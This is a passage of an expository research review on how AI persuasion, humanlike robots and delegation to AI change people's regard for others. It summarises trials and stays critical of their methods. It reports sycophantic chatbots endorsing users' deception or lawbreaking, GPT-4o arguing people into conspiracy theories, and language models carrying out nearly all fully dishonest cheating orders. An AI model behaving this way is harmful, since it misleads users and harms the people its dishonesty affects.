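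It is less clear that people need to have a conversation. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) found that leading models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. But in *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (Walter, 2025), a chatbot used to bring Americans' views closer together did about as well as a fixed text or humans with a financial incentive. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes similar research in which long conversations and tailored messages worked no better than one basic argument.

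The effects also shrink a lot with time. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants five to ten months after the conversations, 2,782 rated their attitudes again. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero.

Their fourth experiment is the most relevant to regard for other people, because participants could give up money for strangers. Each had a £1 bonus and could donate any part of it to Save the Children. The human persuaders came from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. People who talked to them gave about 7 pence more than the control group, while people who talked to the AI gave about 21 pence more. But probably few participants were hostile to the children beforehand, and the AI's task was to tell them what a donation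 would achieve. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another chance to donate and found no detectable effect of either conversation.

### From conspiracy theories to regard for people

Much of the interest in AI persuasion began with *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, by Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand (2024). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, and a chatbot argued against that evidence over three rounds. Their belief fell by about 20%, compared with about 3% in a control group, and the effect was just as large two months later. This surprised many psychologists, who had thought that people hold such beliefs to satisfy psychological needs and that facts would do little to change them.

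In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues used the same method on conspiracy theories that are also a form of prejudice. Early in 2025 they recruited 1,224 Americans who believed at least one of six conspiracy theories about Jews, such as the claim that powerful Jewish families manipulate world events. One group discussed the theory with a chatbot that tried to refute it. A second group discussed working from home with the chatbot, and a third only read that their belief was a dangerous conspiracy theory. On a 100-point scale, belief fell 13 points more in the first group than in the second, and 9 points more than in the third.

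The conversations did not, on average, make people like Jews more (d = 0.04). Most participants had already rated Jews at 50 out of 100 or higher, even though they believed a conspiracy theory about them. But among the 266 who had given lower ratings, refuting the theory raised ratings by 7.3 points more than the conversation about working from home did (d = 0.45). Refuting a false story therefore seems to reduce dislike that rests partly on it.

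It is less certain that this improvement lasted. When the researchers followed up five to six weeks later, belief in the theories was still clearly lower, but when the groups were compared directly, they no longer differed reliably in how the 266 participants rated Jews. Rabb and colleagues estimate that about half of the initial improvement remained. They based that estimate on whether the people who changed most at first were still the most changed later, which is weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups.

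Chatbots' success in changing factual or political beliefs may not carry over to how people regard others, for several reasons. A chatbot can rebut a conspiracy theory with dozens of facts, but an employer who regards his migrant workers as expendable may have no factual error to correct. A chatbot can also tell a man that most of his colleagues disapprove of a slur, but it won't be there when someone uses the slur at lunch. And changing a policy opinion requires little sacrifice, whereas giving more weight to other people's interests can mean paying them more or sharing a neighborhood with them.

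### Trials aimed at prejudice

Few randomized trials have used AI conversations to reduce hostility toward a particular group, and most of those have recruited Americans online. Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?*, measured people's moral values with a questionnaire and then had a chatbot argue for transgender rights in terms of those values. For example, the chatbot might cite unequal laws to someone who cared most about fairness, or medical associations' guidelines to someone who respected authority. Costello, Pennycook and colleagues, in *Deep Canvassing Using AI Reduces Prejudice Toward Undocumented Immigrants*, had a chatbot imitate deep canvassing, a door-to-door method, including its exchange of personal stories.

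In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026), participants talked with a chatbot that played a typical supporter of the opposing party, and tried to learn how that party's supporters think. *Can Conversational AI loosen Us-Versus-Them Boundaries?* (Jeboda, Dovidio and Kunst, 2026) used a chatbot to encourage white Americans to see immigrants from Latin America as fellow Americans. For some participants, the chatbot played down the immigrants' separate identity, and for others it presented that identity as compatible with being American.

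| Trial | Participants | Control group | Effect right afterward | Effect later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crabtree and colleagues | 2,877 | No conversation | 4 to 5 points warmer toward transgender people | After one week, 2 to 4 points, mostly indistinguishable from zero |
| *Deep Canvassing using AI* | 1,108 | Chat about smartphones | Less prejudice against undocumented immigrants (d = 0.12) | After five weeks, 2.6 points less prejudice out of 100 |
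| Lira Luttges and colleagues, longest study | 1,104 Democrats | Chat about cats and dogs | 9.8 points warmer toward Republicans (d = 0.46) | After one week, 1.0 point, indistinguishable from zero |
| Jeboda and colleagues | 658 | Chat about technology | More willing to act for immigrants if the chatbot stressed only a shared identity (d = 0.24) | No follow-up |

The result for transgender people is harder to interpret than the others because the control group didn't talk to anyone. Some of the added warmth may have come from spending several minutes with a chatbot that was plainly pushing for a particular answer. About 12% of the chatbot group also dropped out before the end, compared with 1.5% of the control group, and those who left may have been the ones the chatbot annoyed. The effect remained when Crabtree's team adjusted for the dropouts in several ways, but they could adjust only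 for what they knew about the people who left.

The chatbot's effect on prejudice against undocumented immigrants was small, but no smaller than that of human canvassers in Kalla and Broockman's immigration experiment. On this topic, a chatbot may do about as well as a trained person at a fraction of the cost. Neither did nearly as well as the canvassers in Miami. The chatbot's effect lasted longer than most such effects, and the five-week survey took place during the 2024 election campaign, when immigration was a major issue.

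Only two of the four trials in the table report measuring participants' behavior. In another of their studies, Lira Luttges and colleagues asked 1,069 people to choose between talking with a real supporter of the other party for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes. Of those who had talked to the chatbot that played an opponent, 67% chose the conversation, compared with 61% of those who had chatted about cats and dogs. Participants then had to do what they had chosen. This is a change in behavior, though such a short conversation takes little effort.

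Jeboda and colleagues invited participants to sign up for emails from three organizations that help immigrants. Hardly anyone did, and the conversations made no detectable difference. Crabtree's team asked people whether they intended to sign petitions or speak up for transgender rights, but did not check whether they went on to do so.

The trials differ on what makes these conversations work. Lira Luttges and colleagues compared transcripts and found that the chatbots that played opponents differed from the control chatbots mainly in giving information that contradicted stereotypes, and less in friendliness or empathy. In the deep-canvassing conversations of the trial on undocumented immigrants, by contrast, attitudes changed most when the chatbot asked about a participant's experience of immigration, the participant admitted to having none, and the chatbot then told a specific immigrant's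 story. Purely informational exchanges did not predict a change.

Both studies may be right about their own topic. Democrats greatly underestimated Republicans' support for environmentally friendly products, and information could correct that false belief. People prejudiced against undocumented immigrants may instead need to think about a particular immigrant's life. But neither team randomly varied the amount of information or storytelling, and participants who were already willing to change may have led the chatbot to provide more of both.

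Chatbots might also reach people who avoid talking to political opponents. In another of their studies, Lira Luttges and colleagues asked how many minutes of thinking about death people would accept to avoid a three-minute political conversation. The average was 9.7 minutes if the partner was a real opponent and 5.1 if it was a chatbot playing one. But these people were already in a paid study. It may be harder to get someone who despises immigrants to start such a conversation at home than to change his mind once he does.

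### Effects nobody aimed at

People may ask a chatbot whether they were right to shout at a sister or stop speaking to a friend. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did, even when users described deceiving someone or breaking the law. In three experiments with 2,405 people, a single conversation with a sycophantic AI made participants less willing to take responsibility for a conflict and repair it.

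In an exploratory analysis in the paper's 2025 preprint, the sycophantic AI's replies were less likely to mention the other person in the quarrel or that person's perspective, which may explain the result. A chatbot that only reassures the user is as nonjudgmental as a good canvasser, but unlike the canvasser, it never asks the user to think about what someone else has been through.

The experiments compared a sycophantic AI with a less sycophantic one, so they show that a chatbot's design matters, but not whether people would be more forgiving if they consulted no AI. They also measured what people said they would do. Someone can put off apologizing to a friend without coming to see the friend as disposable, though he may still lose the friend if he consults the same chatbot after every argument. Participants had no obvious reason to look for better advice, since they rated the sycophantic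 AI's answers more highly, trusted it more and were more likely to say they would use it again.

An AI can also pass on a bias without arguing for it. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2025), Moshe Glickman and Tali Sharot showed people groups of faces and asked whether the faces looked more sad or more happy on average. People answered "more sad" slightly too often, about 53% of the time. An AI trained on their answers said "more sad" about 65% of the time. New participants who saw the AI's answers while making the same judgments gradually began to say "more sad" more often. Seeing another human's answers had no such effect.

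The researchers found a similar effect with a social stereotype. When they asked the image generator Stable Diffusion for pictures of financial managers, about 85% of the people shown were white men. After seeing these pictures, participants asked to pick the most likely financial manager from a set of photographs chose a white man about 38% of the time, up from 32%. The experiment measured who participants thought fit a job, not whose interests they thought counted, and it did so soon after they saw the pictures. But while a mistake about sad faces harms nobody, a recruiter who makes this one could turn down good applicants. If developers train the next system on the recruiter's choices, it may learn an even stronger version of the bias.

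### Lowering regard with the same method

If a chatbot can make people think better of a group, the same chatbot with different instructions might make them think worse of it. The clearest evidence that AI can persuade in both directions concerns belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked nearly 4,000 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against it. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale of 0 to 100.

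| Chatbot | Argued for the theory | Argued against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without its safeguards | up 13.6 | down 12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | up 11.9 | down 12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | up 4.6 | down 11.0 |

GPT-4o's ordinary safeguards made almost no difference, but adding a sentence or so about accuracy removed most of the harmful effect while keeping nearly all of the useful one. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. People who heard the case for a theory rated the AI as more informative and collaborative than did those who heard the case against it, so users' satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a chatbot is misleading them.

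These experiments did not measure how people regard any group, but some conspiracy theories are about groups. Rabb and colleagues cite a small British experiment in which people became more prejudiced against Jews after reading a false story that Jews had stayed away from work on September 11, 2001. A chatbot that promoted such a story would probably have a similar effect on at least some people. Instructing a chatbot to be accurate would protect less against prejudice than against conspiracy theories, because a chatbot can turn people against immigrants using only true statements, by describing every crime immigrants commit and nothing else they do.

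A chatbot might also make people think worse of a group by portraying it badly. In the studies of party supporters, the chatbot that played a Republican expressed less concern for environmentally friendly products than real Republicans did. Democrats' views of Republicans still became more accurate, but only because their initial guesses had been even further off. Someone who starts with an accurate view could learn a false one from the same chatbot. The Republicans in the study started with a fairly accurate view of Democrats, and the chatbot playing a Democrat was also too extreme, but their estimates still improved slightly on average.

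Jeboda and colleagues tested whether chatbots could worsen attitudes toward immigrants as well as improve them. Two chatbots stressed a shared identity, while a third told participants that immigrants from Latin America and white Americans had different and perhaps incompatible cultures. Compared with people who had discussed technology, the third chatbot's users were no more likely to see immigrants as a separate group (d = −0.04) and no less willing to act on their behalf (d = 0.04). Fewer signed up for emails from organizations that help immigrants, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

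AI may also be able to drive people apart, and the trial was too small to rule out modest harm. Independent readers confirmed that the divisive chatbot had followed its instructions in nearly every conversation, but participants had probably heard its arguments many times before. The evidence for the good effect is also uncertain, because the researchers left out people who misremembered what the chatbot had talked about. That removed about 35% of those who had heard about a shared American identity but only 2% of the control group, so the people who remained in the two groups may have differed from the start. Everyone had just one conversation of five rounds, and none of these experiments followed anyone with much more exposure, such as a man who talks every evening to a chatbot that agrees with his contempt for immigrants.

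## Do humanlike machines make other people seem less human?

Chatbots influence people through what they say when they argue for or against a group, but a machine might also change how people regard each other simply by seeming human. For example, customers who have just dealt with a sympathetic virtual assistant may think differently of the human operator they speak to next. Two teams of psychologists have studied this possibility and reached nearly opposite conclusions. One found that machines that seem to have feelings make people seem less human, while the other found that robots make people more accepting of other races and religions.

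Both conclusions depend on how people judge by comparison. After thinking about a politician caught in a scandal, people trust politicians in general less. They treat him as typical, so their judgment of other politicians moves toward their judgment of him. Psychologists call this assimilation. The opposite effect, contrast, occurs when people compare themselves with Michael Jordan and rate themselves as less athletic than they otherwise would. He is too extreme to count as typical, so they use him as a standard, and their judgment of themselves moves away from him.

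### Machines that seem to feel

Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, propose that a machine can lower people's view of humanity by assimilation. Their argument has four steps.

1. When a machine seems to understand or express emotion, people credit it with more of a mind.
2. People think of feeling as central to being human, so they start to treat the machine as relevant to what humans are like.
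3. They still credit the machine with much less of a mind than a person has, so their idea of people in general moves down toward the machine.
4. Seeing others as less human, they treat them worse.

Nobody has to fear the machine or dislike people for this to happen.

In Study 1, 195 people watched a video of the two-legged robot Atlas either dancing or doing parkour. They then rated three plans for workers: replacing factory meals with shakes, housing staff in tiny capsule rooms, and tracking warehouse workers' movements with a wristband. On a seven-point scale, support averaged 3.04 in the dance group and 2.64 in the parkour group (d = 0.38). Both averages are below the midpoint, so the dancing robot made people less opposed to the plans, but on average they still opposed them. The two groups did not differ in their general attitude toward humans, which fits the distinction between disliking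 people and giving their interests little weight.

However, participants saw little capacity for feelings even in the dancing robot, which they rated 1.76 out of 7, compared with 1.45 for the parkour robot. Such a small difference would be unlikely to change anyone's idea of humanity, and Study 1 did not measure how human other people seemed to participants.

Study 2 showed 451 people the same videos and told half of them that the robot could also see infrared, ultraviolet, X-rays and heat. Participants then rated how well descriptions such as "mechanical and cold, like a robot" fit people in general. Higher scores in the table mean people seemed less human.

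| Robot's abilities | Dancing | Parkour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.32 | 2.99 |
| With superhuman vision | 2.83 | 3.16 |

The dancing robot made people seem less human when its abilities were ordinary (d = 0.32) and more human when it had abilities no human has (d = −0.37). This reversal is the best evidence that the effect comes from comparing people with the robot. If people had simply felt outclassed, the robot with superhuman vision should have made humans look worse.

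Study 3 tested whether intelligence alone would have the same effect. Kim and McGill had 651 people read about one of three fictional AI services: a therapist that responded to subtle emotions, a program that diagnosed illnesses, or a program that summarized questionnaires. Dehumanization scores averaged 3.12 after the therapist, 2.92 after the diagnostic program and 2.86 after the questionnaire program. The diagnostic program seemed to participants better at thinking than the questionnaire program, but reading about it did not lower their view of other people. Reading about the AI therapist did, mainly by making others seem colder and more mechanical, though the effect was small (d ≈ 0.2).

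The last two studies added choices with real consequences. In Study 4, 280 people read an article that ended by describing either AI's remarkable emotional abilities or its emotional limits. On a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human), the first group placed AI at 41 and a random stranger at 78. The second group placed AI at 27 and the stranger at 83. Everyone then read about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses and chose which gift card they would like if they won a draw. In the first group, 65% chose Amazon, compared with 52% in the second.

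In Study 5, each of 331 people read about one of two versions of a virtual assistant for customer service. One version adapted its tone to customers' emotions, and the other summarized customers' details. Participants could then donate a 25-cent bonus to a mental health fund for the human staff. Among those who read about the version that adapted its tone, 37% donated, compared with 50% of the others.

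Both of these results have other plausible explanations. An article praising AI may make a technology company like Amazon more appealing, whatever readers think of its workers. In Study 5, the assistant that wrote summaries was meant to save customers from repeating themselves to a human operator. That description may have reminded readers that the operators existed.

The true effects are also probably smaller than these estimates. In Study 5, people who read about the emotional assistant rated a human operator as slightly less human (d = 0.23). If that is the true effect, an experiment of this size would detect it only about 55% of the time. The chance is about 62% for the drop in the stranger's rating in Study 4. Yet all eight studies, five main and three supplementary, gave the predicted result. That looks lucky, even though Kim and McGill preregistered the main studies. No independent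 team seems to have published a replication.

*Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes* (2025) provides separate support for the first step of the argument. It found that humanlike design leads users to see an AI as more human, but the expected effects on engagement and trust did not appear everywhere. Seeing a machine as more human may therefore have less effect than expected.

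### Robots as the new outsiders

*Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) starts from the theory of common ingroup identity, which holds that people treat someone better when they think of a group that includes them both. These groups are nested, from family to nation to humanity. The chatbot that encouraged white Americans to see immigrants as fellow Americans used this idea. Jackson and colleagues expected robots to have a similar effect by reminding people that they are all human. For example, a Christian and a Muslim hold different beliefs, but unlike a robot, both are made of flesh and blood.

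| Study | Participants | What brought robots to mind | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 181 | Nothing; a survey asked about anxiety | People more anxious about robots were less prejudiced (correlations of −0.16 to −0.25) |
| 2 | 323 | An article about robots taking jobs | Less anxiety about outsiders and less refusal to live near them (both d = 0.22) |
| 3 | 599 | Rating a humanoid robot as well as human groups | Outsiders rated 7.7 points higher out of 100 |
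| 4 | 729 | Robots among the workers in a wage game | Smaller pay gap between white and Black workers |
| 5 | 583 | Writing about the growing robot workforce | More groups counted as "us", but no change in prejudice |
| 6 | 607 | Reading that robots may soon marry people and run for office | Outsiders rated 5.2 points higher out of 100 |

The paper gives a total of 3,312 participants, though these samples add up to 3,022.

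Study 1 is weak evidence even for a correlation. Before their main analysis, the researchers subtracted each person's average answer from each of that person's answers. Anyone above their own average on one question must then be below it on others, which by itself creates negative correlations.

In Study 2, the comparison group read an article arguing that the rise of robots was largely a myth. Without a neutral group, the results can't show whether the other group's article reduced prejudice or this one increased it. Study 3 avoided this problem, but half of its participants rated a robot as a possible spouse for their child. They may have rated immigrants higher because a human seemed a better match than a robot, without becoming any more willing to welcome an immigrant into the family.

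The wage game in Study 4 is more convincing, because it didn't ask participants to rate how much they liked anyone. Participants played the treasurer of an imaginary community and divided $3,000 in bonuses among its members, seeing one photograph and job title at a time. On average, they gave Black workers $4.67 less than white workers when all the workers were human, and $1.29 less when some were robots. The gap between white and Asian workers also shrank, from $2.58 to $1.18, but that change could easily be due to chance.

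As in the basketball experiments with colored shirts, participants may have replaced one division with another, this time between humans and machines. If robots cannot suffer, treating them as outsiders does little harm. But the money was imaginary and the original gap was less than 5% of the average bonus, so the game doesn't show what people would give up for an outsider in serious need.

Studies 5 and 6 were meant to show, using a mediation test, that common identity was the reason for the change. In Study 5, people who wrote about robots put one more group in the same box as themselves than other participants did. Each extra group went with 0.12 points less anxiety about outsiders on a seven-point scale. The test multiplies these two numbers, which gives an estimated effect through common identity of −0.12 points. Yet the people who wrote about robots were no less anxious about outsiders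 than other participants.

The test can show an effect even when prejudice has not changed, because only the first number comes from random assignment and the second is a correlation. People who identify with many groups may be less prejudiced because of how they grew up, in which case getting them to put one more group in a box would not change their prejudice.

By the same multiplication, common identity accounts for about 2.1 points of the 5.2-point rise in ratings in Study 6. Jackson and colleagues nevertheless concluded that it fully explained the effect, because the remaining three points narrowly missed statistical significance. The instructions had also asked participants to consider how they might feel about other humans as robots spread, which came close to telling them the hypothesis. Kim and McGill's mediation tests share a weakness with those of Jackson and colleagues, because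 Kim and McGill randomly assigned how emotional a machine seemed but could not randomly assign how human people seemed.

### Can both be right?

The two findings could both hold if the effect depends on how people classify the machine. Seeing it as a sort of person would lower their view of people (assimilation), whereas seeing it as a different kind of thing would make humans look more human and more alike (contrast). Kim and McGill's robot with superhuman vision fits this account.

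In an experiment in the appendix to *AI-induced dehumanization*, 844 people read about a furniture website that either had an AI design assistant or did not. The site's style was either humanlike, with a chatty mascot, or plain. Participants then said how many of 5,000 bonus points, worth about $50, they would give to a housing charity if they won them.

| Website | Humanlike style | Plain style |
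|---|---|---|
| With AI | 1,318 points | 1,716 points |
| Without AI | 1,641 points | 1,401 points |

On average, AI made no difference to giving, but people gave less after seeing a humanlike AI than after seeing a plain one. Compared with the websites that had no AI, the humanlike AI seemed to reduce giving and the plain AI seemed to increase it, though neither difference was quite statistically significant. The comparison with no AI matters because most of Kim and McGill's experiments lacked a group that saw no machine. Study 1, for example, can't show whether the dancing robot made people harsher or the parkour robot made them kinder.

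The problem with this reconciliation is that the robot in Jackson's third study was humanoid and the robots in the sixth might soon be marrying people. These are the machines people should be most likely to put in the same category as humans. Jackson and colleagues suggest that robots reduce prejudice when people see them as a group with its own identity, like humanoid factory workers, and may increase it when people see them as mere equipment, like self-checkout machines. Kim and McGill's theory implies nearly the reverse, since a humanoid coworker is more likely than a checkout machine to seem to have feelings.

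The two teams also measured different things. Suppose someone rates the humanness of their own group at 90 and that of immigrants at 80, then changes those ratings to 78 and 75 after meeting a humanlike robot. Kim and McGill would be right that people now seem less human, and Jackson and colleagues would be right that the groups now seem more alike, but the immigrants would still be worse off because their rating fell.

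An experiment could test the two theories against each other. Some participants would watch a humanoid robot with ordinary abilities work alongside people and show convincing emotion. Others would watch the same robot without the emotion, and a third group would see no machine. Everyone would then decide how much money to give up to protect a member of their own group from harm, and how much to protect an outsider. If Kim and McGill's theory is right, people who saw the emotional robot should give up less for both. If Jackson's is right, people who saw either robot should give up more for the outsider than people who saw no machine.

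If the reconciliation is correct, the result should depend on whether participants group the robot with people or with machines. Researchers could measure this grouping as the basketball experiments did, by checking whether participants confuse the robot's remarks with those of its human coworkers.

### What people count as human

People may also respond to AI by changing their idea of what makes someone human. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin describe four experiments with nearly 5,000 participants in an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology. Some participants read about advances in AI, while others read about something else, such as trees, or read nothing. Those who read about AI rated traits they thought AI lacked, such as humor, beliefs and relationships, as more essential to being human than the others did. They did not rate logic, memory or language as less essential.

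Xu et al. (2025) propose instead that people may play down the importance of agency to being human when they see it in robots. If so, people could keep their sense of being special by discounting whatever trait machines acquire. In Santoro and Monin's experiments, however, people gave some traits more weight but did not give others less.

Their result looks encouraging for people whom others dismiss as slow or unskilled, since such people have humor and relationships as much as anyone. But the experiments took place before ChatGPT became popular, and chatbots can now joke and act as companions. Someone who defines humanity by what machines can't do will have to change the definition as machines improve. Valuing humor as a human trait also doesn't commit anyone to protecting a particular worker.

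People who rely on AI may also seem less human to others. *Extended AI Aversion* is subtitled "People Deny Humanness to AI Users", and one of its scenarios is about a manager who has an algorithm review job interviews.

### Cruelty to machines

An older argument concerns how people treat things that are not human. Kant held in his lectures on ethics that people have no duties to animals themselves but should still be kind to them, because a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard toward people. He gave the example of a man who treats his faithful dog as disposable, shooting it once it is too old to earn its keep. On Kant's view, the man does not wrong the dog, but he damages the kindness that he owes to other people. Philosophers call the duty to be kind to animals, understood this way, an indirect duty.

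Kate Darling, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, extended the argument to social robots in 2012. People respond to some robots as if they were alive. Darling argued that someone who gets used to ignoring a robot's cries may also become less responsive to living things, so society may have reason to protect such robots even if they feel nothing. In a workshop the following year, she let people play with robotic dinosaurs and then asked them to destroy the robots, which they at first refused to do.

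The obvious objection is that a dog suffers, so a man who kicks one has to ignore its pain. A man who kicks a robot may know that it feels none, and could be more like an actor in a murder scene. This objection is weaker if people's habits depend more on what they see and hear than on what they believe. The participants in Darling's workshop knew that the dinosaurs were toys and still hesitated, which suggests that knowledge does not completely remove the response. But their hesitation doesn't show that overriding it would make them crueler to people.

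Cruelty to animals and violence toward people tend to go together, but this may be because callous people mistreat both. Violent video games are a closer comparison to robot abuse, since players know that their victims feel nothing. Anna Prescott and colleagues (2018) combined 24 studies that followed young people over time and found that those who played violent games became slightly more physically aggressive. Andrew Przybylski and Netta Weinstein (2019) found no link between violent games and aggressive behavior among about 1,000 British teenagers. If abusing robots has a similar effect, it is probably small for most people.

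Kindness might also carry over. In *Moral spillover in human-AI interaction*, Manoli and Pauketat review research on moral spillover, the transfer of a moral attitude or behavior from one setting or being to another. In one study, people who had interacted with a helpful robot gave more to other humans than people who had interacted with a less helpful one. In another, a hug from a robot increased donations to charities that help people. Children with a dog at home treated a robot dog better than other children did, though families that keep dogs may differ in other ways.

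None of these studies tests Kant's claim directly. The helpful robot set an example, and the hugging robot put people in a good mood. To test the claim, researchers would have to randomly assign some people to mistreat a robot and then see how they treated a person. Manoli and Pauketat also point to research on environmental behavior, which finds that people who take one green action often intend to take others but don't necessarily follow through.

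According to Darling's indirect-duty argument, a robot that cries when someone hits it is dangerous because people may learn to ignore crying. Kim and McGill's theory implies that the same robot could lower people's regard for humans even if everyone treated it kindly. A robot that did not appear to suffer would avoid both problems.

### Longer exposure

The experiments by Kim and McGill and by Jackson and colleagues took place online, and participants gave their answers in the same session in which they saw the robot or read about AI. They show that a video or an article can change what people say about others, and sometimes a small choice they make, for at least a few minutes. They do not show a lasting change in attitude. The brief exercises against racial bias also worked immediately, but their effects were gone within days.

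With daily chatbot use, the effect could build up, or it could wear off as the machine becomes familiar. The Nautilus article *Are You in Danger of Becoming a Robot?* describes scientists who fear that regular conversations with AI will make "reduced personhood" seem normal, but they have only proposed experiments to test this.

The closest thing to a long test is Guingrich and Graziano's (2025) *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*. It randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika, a popular companion chatbot, or play word games for at least ten minutes a day for 21 days. On average, the chatbot had no significant effect on participants' loneliness, social health or relationships. But with about 90 people in each group, the trial could easily have missed effects as small as most of those Kim and McGill reported.

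People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike also reported that it had a greater impact on their relationships with family and friends. Guingrich and Graziano think this happens because a machine that seems conscious engages the ways of thinking people use with each other, so habits carry over. But they measured impact by how far each answer was from neutral, so a user who found the chatbot very helpful and one who found it very harmful got the same score. They also did not assign anyone to see the chatbot as humanlike. People who wanted company were more likely to see it that way, and they may also have been more likely to notice any change in their relationships.

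Cathy Fang and colleagues (2025) ran a larger trial, in which 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks. Those who used it more were lonelier and socialized less at the end. Since participants chose how much to use it, loneliness may have caused the heavier use.

Both trials measured users' own social lives, so they may not have detected changes in how users regard people they don't know. A user could keep all his friends and still come to care less about the warehouse workers who pack his orders.

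## Do people care less about others when AI stands between them?

Software often tells warehouse workers which item to fetch next and how quickly, and the manager who sets the pace may never meet them. Software that stands between people in this way can affect how they treat each other, even if it doesn't argue for anything or seem human. It may make it easier for managers to order harmful things and overlook the harm, even if they would sincerely say that the workers matter.

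### How people do harm without changing their values

The psychologist Albert Bandura spent decades studying how people with ordinary moral standards come to hurt others. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes these standards as working through self-sanctions, such as the guilt people expect to feel after breaking them. Bandura used the term "moral disengagement" for cases where people keep their standards but stop applying the sanctions to a particular act.

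According to *Selective Moral Disengagement* (2002), people can harm others without giving up their moral standards by changing how they see the act, their own part in it, the harm or the victim. For example, a manager who believes that employees matter may have to cut 200 jobs. She can call the cuts "rightsizing" and tell herself that they will save the company. The board ordered them and a consultant drew up the list, so she feels that the decision was hardly hers. She never sees what happens to the people who leave, and she can suppose that the weaker ones brought it on themselves.

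She therefore doesn't regard people as disposable. If she had to sit down with one of the 200 and admit she had chosen him, she would probably feel awful, whereas a manager who found him disposable would feel nothing. The man loses his job either way. But if the problem is disengagement, restoring the manager's sense of responsibility could help, while it would do little for someone who gives the man's interests no weight to begin with.

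In 1975 Bandura, Bill Underwood and Michael Fromson tested two of these mechanisms on 72 male students. In teams of three, the students supervised another group and punished its bad decisions with what they thought were electric shocks, choosing an intensity from 1 to 10. Some believed they were personally responsible for the shock they chose, and others believed the team shared responsibility. They also overheard an assistant describe the other group as perceptive and understanding, as an "animalistic, rotten bunch", or in neutral terms.

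Students gave stronger shocks when they shared responsibility, but how the group was described mattered more. Shocks to the "rotten" group rose to an average intensity of about 7, with the largest increase when punishment was failing to improve the group's decisions. Shocks to the "perceptive" group stayed low even when responsibility was shared. Some students may have taken the insult as a hint about what the experimenters wanted, but the result suggests that sharing responsibility leads to less extra harshness when people have been reminded that the victims are human.

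Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s included tests of how distance from a victim affects people's willingness to hurt him. An experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly severe shocks, which were fake. When the man was in another room, 65% of participants went to the maximum. That fell to 40% when he was in the same room and to 30% when they had to hold his hand on a metal plate. When someone else pressed the switch and the participant only did a supporting task, 37 out of 40 stayed until the end. Some participants suspected that the shocks weren't real, so these percentages are rough, but people clearly found it easier to continue when they neither touched the victim nor pressed the switch.

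### Handing the task to a machine

A decision-maker who uses AI can be in the position of Milgram's assistant, because the AI carries out the act and the victim may be far away. AI can also let people ask for something without stating it outright. *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this in 13 experiments.

In the first, 597 people saw the results of ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point reported. An honest player could expect about 35 cents, while someone who always reported a 6 would earn 60. One group reported the rolls themselves. The other groups had a machine report for them, and the researchers varied how participants instructed it.

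| How participants reported | Participants who were honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | About 95% |
| Told the machine what to report for each number | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

A second experiment let people choose whether to delegate. About half did, and their honesty under each method was nearly the same. Turning a dial partway toward profit is less clearly a lie than reporting a 6, so the last row may overstate the cheating. But the main results held when the researchers compared the reported numbers instead of sorting people into honest and dishonest.

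How people gave instructions seems to have mattered more than whether a machine received them. When 390 people wrote instructions in their own words, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same as among people who had to spell out a rule for every number. They did not clearly ask machines to cheat more than they asked human assistants to. The dial made dishonesty easier because people could turn it without putting the lie into words. An employer could give a human assistant the same vague order, but in software such orders are a standard part of the controls.

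Human assistants obeyed only about 25 to 40% of fully dishonest requests, although they lost money by refusing. In the die game, three of the four language models obeyed 98% of these requests, and the fourth obeyed 79%. Adding an explicit ban on misreporting to the user's instructions reduced the models' compliance more than a general reminder about honesty did. Newer models have since replaced all four and may refuse more often. But the comparison shows that an organization may lose a check on dishonest orders when it replaces clerks with AI. Some clerks balk at a bad order, and whoever gave it then has to repeat it more plainly or drop it.

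Cheating in the die game is weak evidence of disregard for other people, because it only took money from a research budget. A second game provides better evidence. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, and 35% of what they declared went to the Red Cross, which most of them said they supported. On average, they told machine assistants to declare 82.9% of their income and human assistants to declare 85.0%, so they withheld slightly more from the charity when a machine did the declaring. That fits Bandura's theory, in which behavior gets worse while values stay the same, but keeping a few cents from a charity is much less serious than treating its beneficiaries as expendable.

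To measure disregard for others, Köbis and colleagues would have needed a task in which participants' choices harmed someone. Participants could have instructed a machine using a dial that ran from "maximize my bonus" to "protect the other player", with each extra cent coming out of a real stranger's pay. If they took more from the stranger through the machine than they did directly, but took less again once they saw exactly what the machine had done, they would still care about the stranger and would have been avoiding the thought of him. If seeing the damage made no difference, their dial settings would show how little they cared.

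### Working for an algorithm

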